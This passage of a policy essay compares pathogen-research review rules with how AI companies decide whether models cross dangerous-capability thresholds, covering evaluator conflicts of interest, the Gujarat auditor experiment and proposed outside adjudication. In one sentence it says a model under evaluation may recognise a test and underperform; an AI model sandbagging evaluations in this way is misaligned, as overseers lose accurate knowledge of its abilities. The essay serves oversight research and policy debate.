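By September 2022, the group had reviewed three proposals in nearly five years, all involving flu and all from the NIH's infectious disease institute. Two were older projects that the government had paused in 2014, and the NIH followed the group's recommendation on both. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but the NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The review, or the prospect of the precautions, may have led to a safer experiment.

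It is hard to know whether three is too few. Most research on pathogens does not make them more dangerous, so a small number could be right. But in 2014, when the government paused funding for experiments expected to enhance flu and two kinds of coronavirus, the NIH identified 21 affected projects. That pause used a different definition, and some of those projects had presumably ended or changed by 2017. The gap still suggests that the number of reviews depends heavily on how officials read the rule.

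### "Reasonably anticipated"

GAO found that the health department had no standard for the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could interpret the phrase subjectively and inconsistently, so the department could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that the department write a standard, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

Under this wording, honest officials could reach opposite findings. One might refer a proposal only if it is more likely than not to produce an enhanced virus, and another if the chance is at least 10%. They would disagree about every experiment with a probability between 10% and 50%, even if they agreed about the science. If missing a dangerous experiment is nineteen times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, the cutoff should be 5%, so both officials are too lenient.

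The Boston researchers were testing which part of the virus made the difference between the two parent strains, so they could reasonably have expected the hybrid's lethality to fall between the two. It was clearly possible that the hybrid would be more lethal than Omicron, but unlikely that it would be more lethal than the early strain. An official would therefore have had to choose which parent to compare it with before estimating the probability of greater lethality.

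Federal scientists and other grantees had done similar work without a public rebuke. Zimmer and Mueller describe two examples:

| Where | Who paid | Tested on | How officials treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | The university, using tools from NIH grants | Mice | The NIH learned of it from the published draft and objected |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The government | Mice | Internal committees decided that the framework did not apply |
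| University of Texas Medical Branch | Partly the government | Mostly cells | The NIH did not refer it to the departmental group |

The FDA had also given mice coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike. It argued that its hybrid was not "a new version of the virus" and that its scientists had wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Outside experts objected that the framework is based on what an experiment can be expected to produce, and that a scientist trying to weaken a virus can still strengthen it by mistake. The Texas work was probably less risky because most of it did not use live animals, but the NIH did not explain why it had not referred that work.

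Syra Madad, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the Boston experiment seemed to meet the criteria for review. Other scientists expected that it would have passed review. Both can be right, because deciding that an experiment needs review doesn't mean deciding that nobody should do it. People often treated the two decisions as the same in the public argument.

### Why not use a list?

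A list of dangerous pathogens would remove much of this uncertainty. The United States already has one, the select agent list, which includes Ebola and the flu virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Anyone who works with a listed pathogen generally has to register and accept inspections, regardless of who funds the research. These rules have the force of law, unlike the 2017 framework.

But a list covers only what its authors foresaw. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes how, in November 2021, the health department added to the list hybrids that combine the COVID-19 virus with virulence factors from the original SARS virus. That entry did not cover the Boston hybrid, which combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

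Listing the COVID-19 virus itself would have regulated the experiment, along with an enormous amount of ordinary work. Officials told GAO that listing it would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories diagnosing and treating patients. The law lets the department waive the requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days, and the pandemic lasted years. A new pathogen is therefore likely to stay off the list when scientists are most eager to experiment on it.

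### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace the 2017 framework and the separate rules on dual-use research. It has two categories. Category 1 covers dual-use research of concern on listed agents and toxins. Category 2 covers experiments expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and these also need a departmental review.

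The investigator makes the first assessment and must keep reassessing as the work continues. If the research appears to fall into either category, a committee at the institution, called the institutional review entity, checks the finding and helps draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then makes its own determination, which is final, and decides whether to accept the plan and fund the work.

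The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is a clear improvement because it rules out reading the phrase as "more likely than not". But the definition still doesn't give a number, and experts who put the chance of an outcome at 3% could disagree about whether that is trivial.

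Two other changes bear on the Boston case. The old framework required a pathogen to be likely "highly virulent", a poor fit for COVID-19, which kills a small share of the people who catch it but spreads to a great many. The new policy includes pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. It also counts helping a virus evade existing immunity as an enhancement. Omicron's spike evades immunity much better than the early strain's, so the hybrid could have qualified as enhanced even when compared with the early strain, as the university preferred. Reviewers would still have had to decide whether it posed a significant threat when Omicron was already circulating.

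Universities had a year to prepare. Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the chair briefed the biosafety committee on changes to the university's own policy on dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens. A separate committee had already reviewed the changes.

Institutions differ greatly in how well they can do this work. Gillum and Vogel (2022) explain in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that each institution interprets federal policy for itself, without a standard review procedure or even a standard definition of a biosafety officer. Federal grants do not pay for biosafety staff as part of a research project, and the jobs are often badly paid, with high turnover. A policy that relies more on institutions will produce more consistent findings only if those institutions have staff qualified to make them.

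### The order of May 2025

The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the same White House office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order called for stricter oversight of what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, and for penalties that could include losing federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It also directed the office to issue guidance on suspending federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready.

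In June 2025, the NIH suspended funding for projects it considered to involve this research. Officials had to sort existing grants using the order's definition before the policy meant to set out the details existed. In January 2026, more than four months after the deadline for that policy, GAO described the suspension as lasting until the policy was in place. GAO also reported that, as of December 2025, the health department had not implemented GAO's 2023 recommendation to develop a standard for identifying which proposals need review.

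The order shifted the burden of delay to researchers. Under the 2017 framework, an experiment already under way could generally continue while officials considered whether it needed review. Under the suspension, the researchers have to wait, and the White House office that has to finish the policy loses no funding if it is late. Making researchers wait is reasonable when their experiment could start a pandemic, but if somebody has put it in the wrong category, they lose months of work, and perhaps staff, for no benefit.

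### Missed experiments and false alarms

False alarms matter more when a finding has more severe consequences. Suppose the NIH has 1,000 projects on pathogens and five of them would produce an enhanced one. A test that catches all five but flags 5% of the others will flag about 55 projects, and about 50 of those will be false alarms. Two weeks of expert review for each flagged project is a small burden for finding the five, but scientists have good reason to object if a flag stops their funding indefinitely.

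Definitions can easily become this broad. In its 2026 report, GAO counted as gain-of-function research "of concern" anything that changes a microorganism's traits in a way that could increase the risk of human illness or death. This included experiments on a self-spreading vaccine intended to protect wild animals from Ebola. GAO acknowledged that the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to spread from animals to people, but included them because they had made another kind of pathogen more infectious. GAO was surveying the literature, so its choice did not affect any grants, but an official applying the same definition could stop research that most people would want to continue.

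Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, mainly wanted officials to make clear "what paperwork we need to fill out" and let scientists get on with their work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, worried that new rules would make it harder to understand viruses that had killed millions. Hybrids can save scientists months of waiting for patient samples and help them judge whether people need a new booster, so a false alarm that delays this work can also lead to deaths.

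Other critics think the system misses too much. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, was concerned that the funding agency had not identified the Boston work as possibly needing review, and argued that any recommendation without the force of law would "not add up to anything". Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, wanted researchers to justify proposed experiments by real, practical benefits. Inglesby pointed out that nobody is responsible for scanning the scientific literature, so chance determines which experiments the public hears about.

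The two camps also disagree about how much is lost when research stops. Of the eight experts GAO asked about gain-of-function research of concern, seven thought it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO's literature review found no outbreak that had definitively resulted from such research, though one of the experts was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. People with such different views would disagree about where to draw the line even if they agreed on what an experiment was likely to produce.

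Investigators know the most about their experiments and have the most to lose from a review. Even an honest investigator can easily believe the work is routine, especially when colleagues elsewhere have done the same thing without trouble. The university shares much of their interest in avoiding a review because it wants the grants and publications, but it also needs good relations with its neighbours and would suffer badly from an accident. Its committee can judge better than a federal official whether the laboratory follows its own rules, but would find it harder to tell a prominent scientist that an experiment isn't worth doing.

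A funding agency has usually judged a proposal scientifically valuable before it considers referring it, so it has some reason to hope that the rule does not apply. After a scandal its incentives reverse, because an agency under attack in Congress has more to gain from criticising a grantee than from explaining its own past decisions. The NIH publicly objected to the Boston experiment, which it had not funded, but gave no reason for having let similar work through.

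Political appointees have the advantage of not depending on the research, but they answer to voters who lived through a pandemic, many of whom believe a laboratory caused it. An appointee who lets a dangerous project continue could face questions for years, while one who stops a harmless project will seldom be asked about the vaccine it might have led to. This encourages broad findings even when the science hasn't changed, just as a funder's interest in its own grants encourages narrow ones.

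In March 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to give the decision to an independent board, whose approval would be required for federal funding of high-risk life sciences research. The board would have no stake in the grants that the NIH had chosen. But it would review proposals for federal money, and Boston University paid for its experiment itself.

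## Incentives to delay a declaration, and proposals to move the decision outside the company

The bills in Congress would take decisions about funding risky pathogen research away from agencies with a stake in the outcome. AI companies have an even larger stake in their own threshold findings, because declaring that a threshold has been crossed can delay a product that cost them billions. The rule for deciding under uncertainty gives a rough idea of how much that stake can distort a decision, even if everyone involved is honest.

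### When the company bears a tenth of the harm

Under that rule, the cutoff for declaring a crossing is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed crossing. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 19, that is 5%. A company bears most of the cost of a false alarm itself, in delayed sales and unnecessary safeguards. But if someone uses its model in an attack, most of the victims will be other people. Suppose the company bears only a tenth of that harm. A missed crossing then costs it 1.9, and its cutoff becomes

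1 / (1 + 1.9) ≈ 34%.

If the probability of a crossing is 20%, declaring has an expected loss of 0.8. Holding off has an expected loss to the company of 0.38 (0.2 × 1.9), so the company holds off. But the expected loss to everyone from holding off is 3.8, nearly five times the loss from declaring.

A company might plausibly pay for only a tenth of the damage it causes. If it had $100 billion in assets and caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay no more than that, even if a court held it liable for everything.

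The cutoff depends on how much of each cost the company bears:

| Company's cost of a false alarm | Company's cost of a missed crossing | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All of *F* | All of *M* | 5% |
| All of *F* | Half of *M* | 10% |
| All of *F* | A tenth of *M* | 34% |
| Twice *F* | A tenth of *M* | 51% |
| A tenth of *F* | A tenth of *M* | 5% |

A company's cost can exceed *F* if customers switch to a rival during the delay, because the rival gains what the company loses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The last row of the table suggests that lowering the cost of declaring is an alternative to punishment. If that cost is low enough, a company that bears little of the harm will still set the line in the right place.

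Fines as small as those in SB 53 barely change the cutoff, the probability of a crossing above which declaring one is in the company's financial interest. Suppose a false alarm costs the company $100 million and a missed crossing costs it $190 million, a tenth of the total harm. If the company were also sure to be fined $1 million for a missed crossing, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, the cutoff would fall from 34.5% to 34.4%. Lowering it to 5% would require a penalty of $1.71 billion, or twice that if the company had a 50% chance of avoiding it.

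Liability could do more, because it makes the company pay for a larger share of the harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but he and Amodei both think liability is not enough by itself. One good reason to agree with them is that a company can pay only a limited amount.

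### Avoiding a declaration without lying

The calculation assumes that the company estimates the probability honestly. But the company also gathers most of the evidence, and it can avoid a declaration in several ways without making a false statement.

| Method | Documented instance | Evidence about the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Test late | Google's framework lets it skip the full assessment for releases to a few trusted testers | Google limits this to releases it considers low-risk |
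| Elicit weakly | Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked basic techniques | Anthropic disclosed this itself, which suggests a mistake |
| Retire a test | OpenAI is considering dropping two biology tests on which it counted Astra as above the threshold | The tests may be saturated, and OpenAI still rated Astra High |
| Reword the threshold | Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research when it was becoming hard to rule out | Unknown; the plans predated the model, but the timing was convenient |
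| Leave the finding open | Google released Deep Think before deciding whether it had reached the critical level | Unknown; Google added safeguards in the meantime |

None of these instances proves bad faith, and most have a reasonable explanation, but a company acting in bad faith could give the same explanations.

Outsiders can notice some ways of delaying a declaration more easily than others. A company that rewords a threshold has to publish the new wording, and one that retires a test leaves a gap in its next system card. Nvidia's chips designed to fall just below the export limits were equally easy to spot, since anyone could read the data sheets. Weak elicitation is harder to notice because its only visible result is a low score, which a weak model would also produce. Critics may therefore pay too much attention to rewritten policies and too little to how hard a company tried to find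 a dangerous ability.

### Reasons to declare too readily

A company can also gain from declaring a crossing, because a model capable enough to be dangerous suggests to customers and investors that the company is at the frontier. When Anthropic proposed new rules in June 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Investors also do not necessarily punish caution. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after it announced a waiting period before using new models to improve later ones. However, that announcement was not a threshold declaration, and the rise may have had other causes.

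Declaring a crossing can give a company some legal protection, because a company that also applies the required safeguards is harder to accuse of ignoring its own framework. But a plaintiff could cite the declaration if those safeguards fail.

A declaration also gives a company a publicly acceptable reason to restrict access. It may already want to because it is short of computing power or worried that rivals will train models on its model's answers. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyberattack features to a small group, and Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon. Both gave safety reasons, and no public evidence shows that either had a commercial motive.

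These benefits reduce the company's cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards already exist and that cost falls to 0.1, a company that bears a tenth of the harm will declare once the probability reaches 5% (0.1 ÷ 2.0). This may help explain why precautionary findings became common in biology, where companies had built safeguards in advance. But if the publicity is worth more than the delay costs, the company gains from declaring at any probability, and users bear the cost of the false alarms.

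### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside evaluator does not remove the conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

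The factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

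- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

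The colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors, to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

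The factories also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit.

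### How much of this applies to AI evaluators?

AI companies also choose most of their outside evaluators. An evaluator that wants the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had, and the Gujarat experiment shows that rules against cheating may not be enough to overcome that incentive. The share of Gujarat's audits that were false, 29%, is no basis for estimating the share of AI evaluations that are. Irregular's report on Astra and METR's review of the Opus 4.6 finding show no sign of having been softened, even though Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review.

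The hardest part to copy is checking the auditor's work. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney with the same equipment to find out whether the auditor was right, and a second AI evaluator can repeat a test and find a false score. But if the two evaluators disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, there is no correct answer to compare their judgments with. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with each other, which might encourage them to give the answer they expect from others.

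Later results might give a better measure of an evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something and another team soon gets the same model to do it, the first evaluator's elicitation was too weak. A regulator could record such failures and use them to set evaluators' future pay. This would work better for cyberattack, where a working exploit is hard to dispute, than for biological weapons.

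Random rechecks are also less likely to catch an evaluator that writes few reports. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each could audit many factories. If a regulator rechecks a fifth of the readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An AI evaluator that writes only two misleading reports has a 36% chance, and the regulator would have to recheck about two-thirds of evaluators' reports to raise that to 89%. Random assignment also gives less protection when few evaluators are qualified, because each can expect to be assigned to the same company again.

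In the Gujarat audits, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. AI evaluations have a similar weakness, because the company controls which version of the model an evaluator sees and for how long, and the model itself may recognise a test and underperform.

Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. According to Duflo and colleagues, pollution fell because factories expected the regulator to now see reliable reports. More truthful AI evaluations would have less effect if no one could act on them.

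### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments adopt similar requirements for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would still assess its own models but would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish any disagreement about the level of risk.

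Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out whoever will ask the least of them. Its remedies overlap with half of the Gujarat reform:

| Gujarat reform | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases |
| Payment from a central pool | Governments could provide funding or arrange pooled funding |
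| Repeat measurements of a random sample | No equivalent |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No equivalent, though agencies could rate evaluators |

Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Rigour is easier to judge than accuracy, but a well-argued report can still be wrong. Assigning evaluators to companies and funding them from a pool are also only suggestions, so a legislature could adopt the framework and still let companies choose and pay their evaluators.

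The choice of evaluator could matter a great deal under one of Anthropic's options for enforcement. A government agency could fine a company or prohibit it from deploying further models only if it found that a required report was missing, that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or that the company or the evaluator had identified a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act solely on its own experts' assessment of the risk.

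This option would serve its purpose of protecting companies from arbitrary officials, but it would leave the finding to the company and the evaluator. If an agency could order a second evaluation by an evaluator of its choice, it could challenge a doubtful finding without substituting its own opinion. Anthropic does say that a government evaluation function could eventually replace private evaluators.

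### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what the company tested and what it left out. Employees are also the most likely to notice that a team stopped testing too early. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with an evaluator.

The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

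The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help with a safety review. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI enforced one selectively. The dismissals can still affect later evaluations. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably be less willing to volunteer information, including the doubts about a test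 that an evaluator most needs to hear.

Anthropic has written protections for staff who report that it is breaking its scaling policy. They can report anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But most of these protections cover only reports of a policy breach, and someone who thinks a test was weak may not be reporting one.

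The June framework would prohibit retaliation against people who report in good faith to the government "or other appropriate recipients", but it does not specify whether outside evaluators qualify. A law could name licensed evaluators as appropriate recipients and define what employees may show them.

### Amodei's November plan and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. They could then see discarded tests and ask questions instead of waiting for someone to volunteer information. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

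Amodei also wants government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his proposal that government be able to block releases as well as "internal frontier training/deployments". Government would follow a defined administrative process when deciding, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The proposal goes further than the June framework, whose blocking powers mainly concerned deployment. Amodei also concedes the main point about self-assessment, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

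Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgment calls unavoidable. He still supports the power to block models because "it’s better than trusting the companies", but he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach capability thresholds. A cap would require someone to count chips instead of judging what a model can do, though it would also restrict research that poses little danger.

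Another of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to improve later ones. The wait would be the default, so a company could not avoid it by leaving a risk finding open. But it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide which models qualify. A company could release a series of slightly better models and argue that none qualified.

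Lifland estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He calls this estimate generous because it assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept the policy throughout.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that they can afford to follow but new competitors cannot. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) argues from the opposite political direction that AI needs regulation but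 Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

The charge of regulatory capture deserves attention because Anthropic would benefit if rivals had to slow down. The June framework limits one form of capture because it would exempt start-ups that earn less than $500 million from AI and spend less than $1 billion on research, however much compute they used. A subtler risk is that the largest companies would supply the tests, the experts and the definition of a qualified evaluator, so everyone would measure danger in the way that suits those companies.

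But Anthropic's motives do not settle who should make the finding. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported Sacks's view that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was becoming a panic. His approach would leave the decision with the same companies he accuses of seeking to capture the regulator. Government can also have a stake in the answer, as the 25% duty on licensed chips and the NIH's role in the bird flu dispute illustrate, so moving a decision outside the company helps only if the new decision-maker has less to gain from a particular answer.

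### A shared limit measured by perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before building more capable systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure for these limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that companies could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

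Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability *q*, the loss on that token is −ln *q*. The average over a long text is the model's loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e^L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

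The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

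The limit would share some advantages of a compute threshold, because a company can calculate its model's loss early and without arguing about what counts as meaningful help. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone for this reason.

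The figure, unlike a compute count, depends on the text and on how the company divides it into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75, and only the second model would appear to have passed 0.76.

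Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a common test text, which would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would predict it too well. An outside body could hold the text and run the measurement. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's names an outside verifier.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that scores measured on each company's private code are not comparable, but objected more fundamentally that companies that limit pretraining can put more effort into reinforcement learning, which comes later. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The whole difference arose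 after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would not have detected it.

Kaplan also called perplexity easy to game in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A company close to the limit could, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The model's loss on the test would stay above the limit, much as the processing performance of Nvidia's H20 chip stayed below the US export-control threshold of 2,400.

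Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a measure that covers later training. But the more measures companies add, the more judgment someone needs to combine them. Perplexity also does not distinguish a model that can help make a virus from one that is merely good at predicting code. Companies could use perplexity to decide when to stop and look for danger, but they would need a separate test to determine whether the model is dangerous.

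### What an outside adjudicator would need

Anthropic's scaling policy states that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so it does not cover whether Anthropic's findings were right.

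An outside adjudicator that adopted the companies' thresholds would be applying vague standards. The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks in 2025 and found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not clearly link their thresholds to particular tests or scores. xAI did set numerical criteria, such as a model answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but did not tie them to specific threats or safeguards. An adjudicator would therefore have to decide what evidence counts before reviewing any, preferably before the model existed. Otherwise a company could fairly complain that the standard had changed after it finished training the model.

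Access to the published report would not be enough, as METR found with Opus 4.6. For a finding that a model is below a threshold, an adjudicator would need at least:

- a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, with the best tools and scaffold the company has
- all the test results, including those from tests the company dropped and from earlier versions of the model
- a record of how much time and computing power went into elicitation
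- the right to question staff and to order further tests

The third item takes little effort to provide and would help expose weak elicitation. If a score was still rising when the company stopped, the adjudicator could refuse to accept it as evidence that the model had reached its limit.

The adjudicator would also need a rule on whether the company can release the model before a decision is made. A company that can release it in the meantime gains by supplying evidence slowly. Requiring the company to hold the model back would give it a reason to supply evidence quickly, but would also let a slow or hostile adjudicator block a harmless model without ever making a finding. A fixed deadline would limit this, provided that the law also specified what happens if the evidence is still unclear when the deadline passes. Allowing release at that point would reward the company for stalling. Holding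 the model back until the company produced better evidence would put the burden of proof on the company, and someone else would judge whether it had been met.
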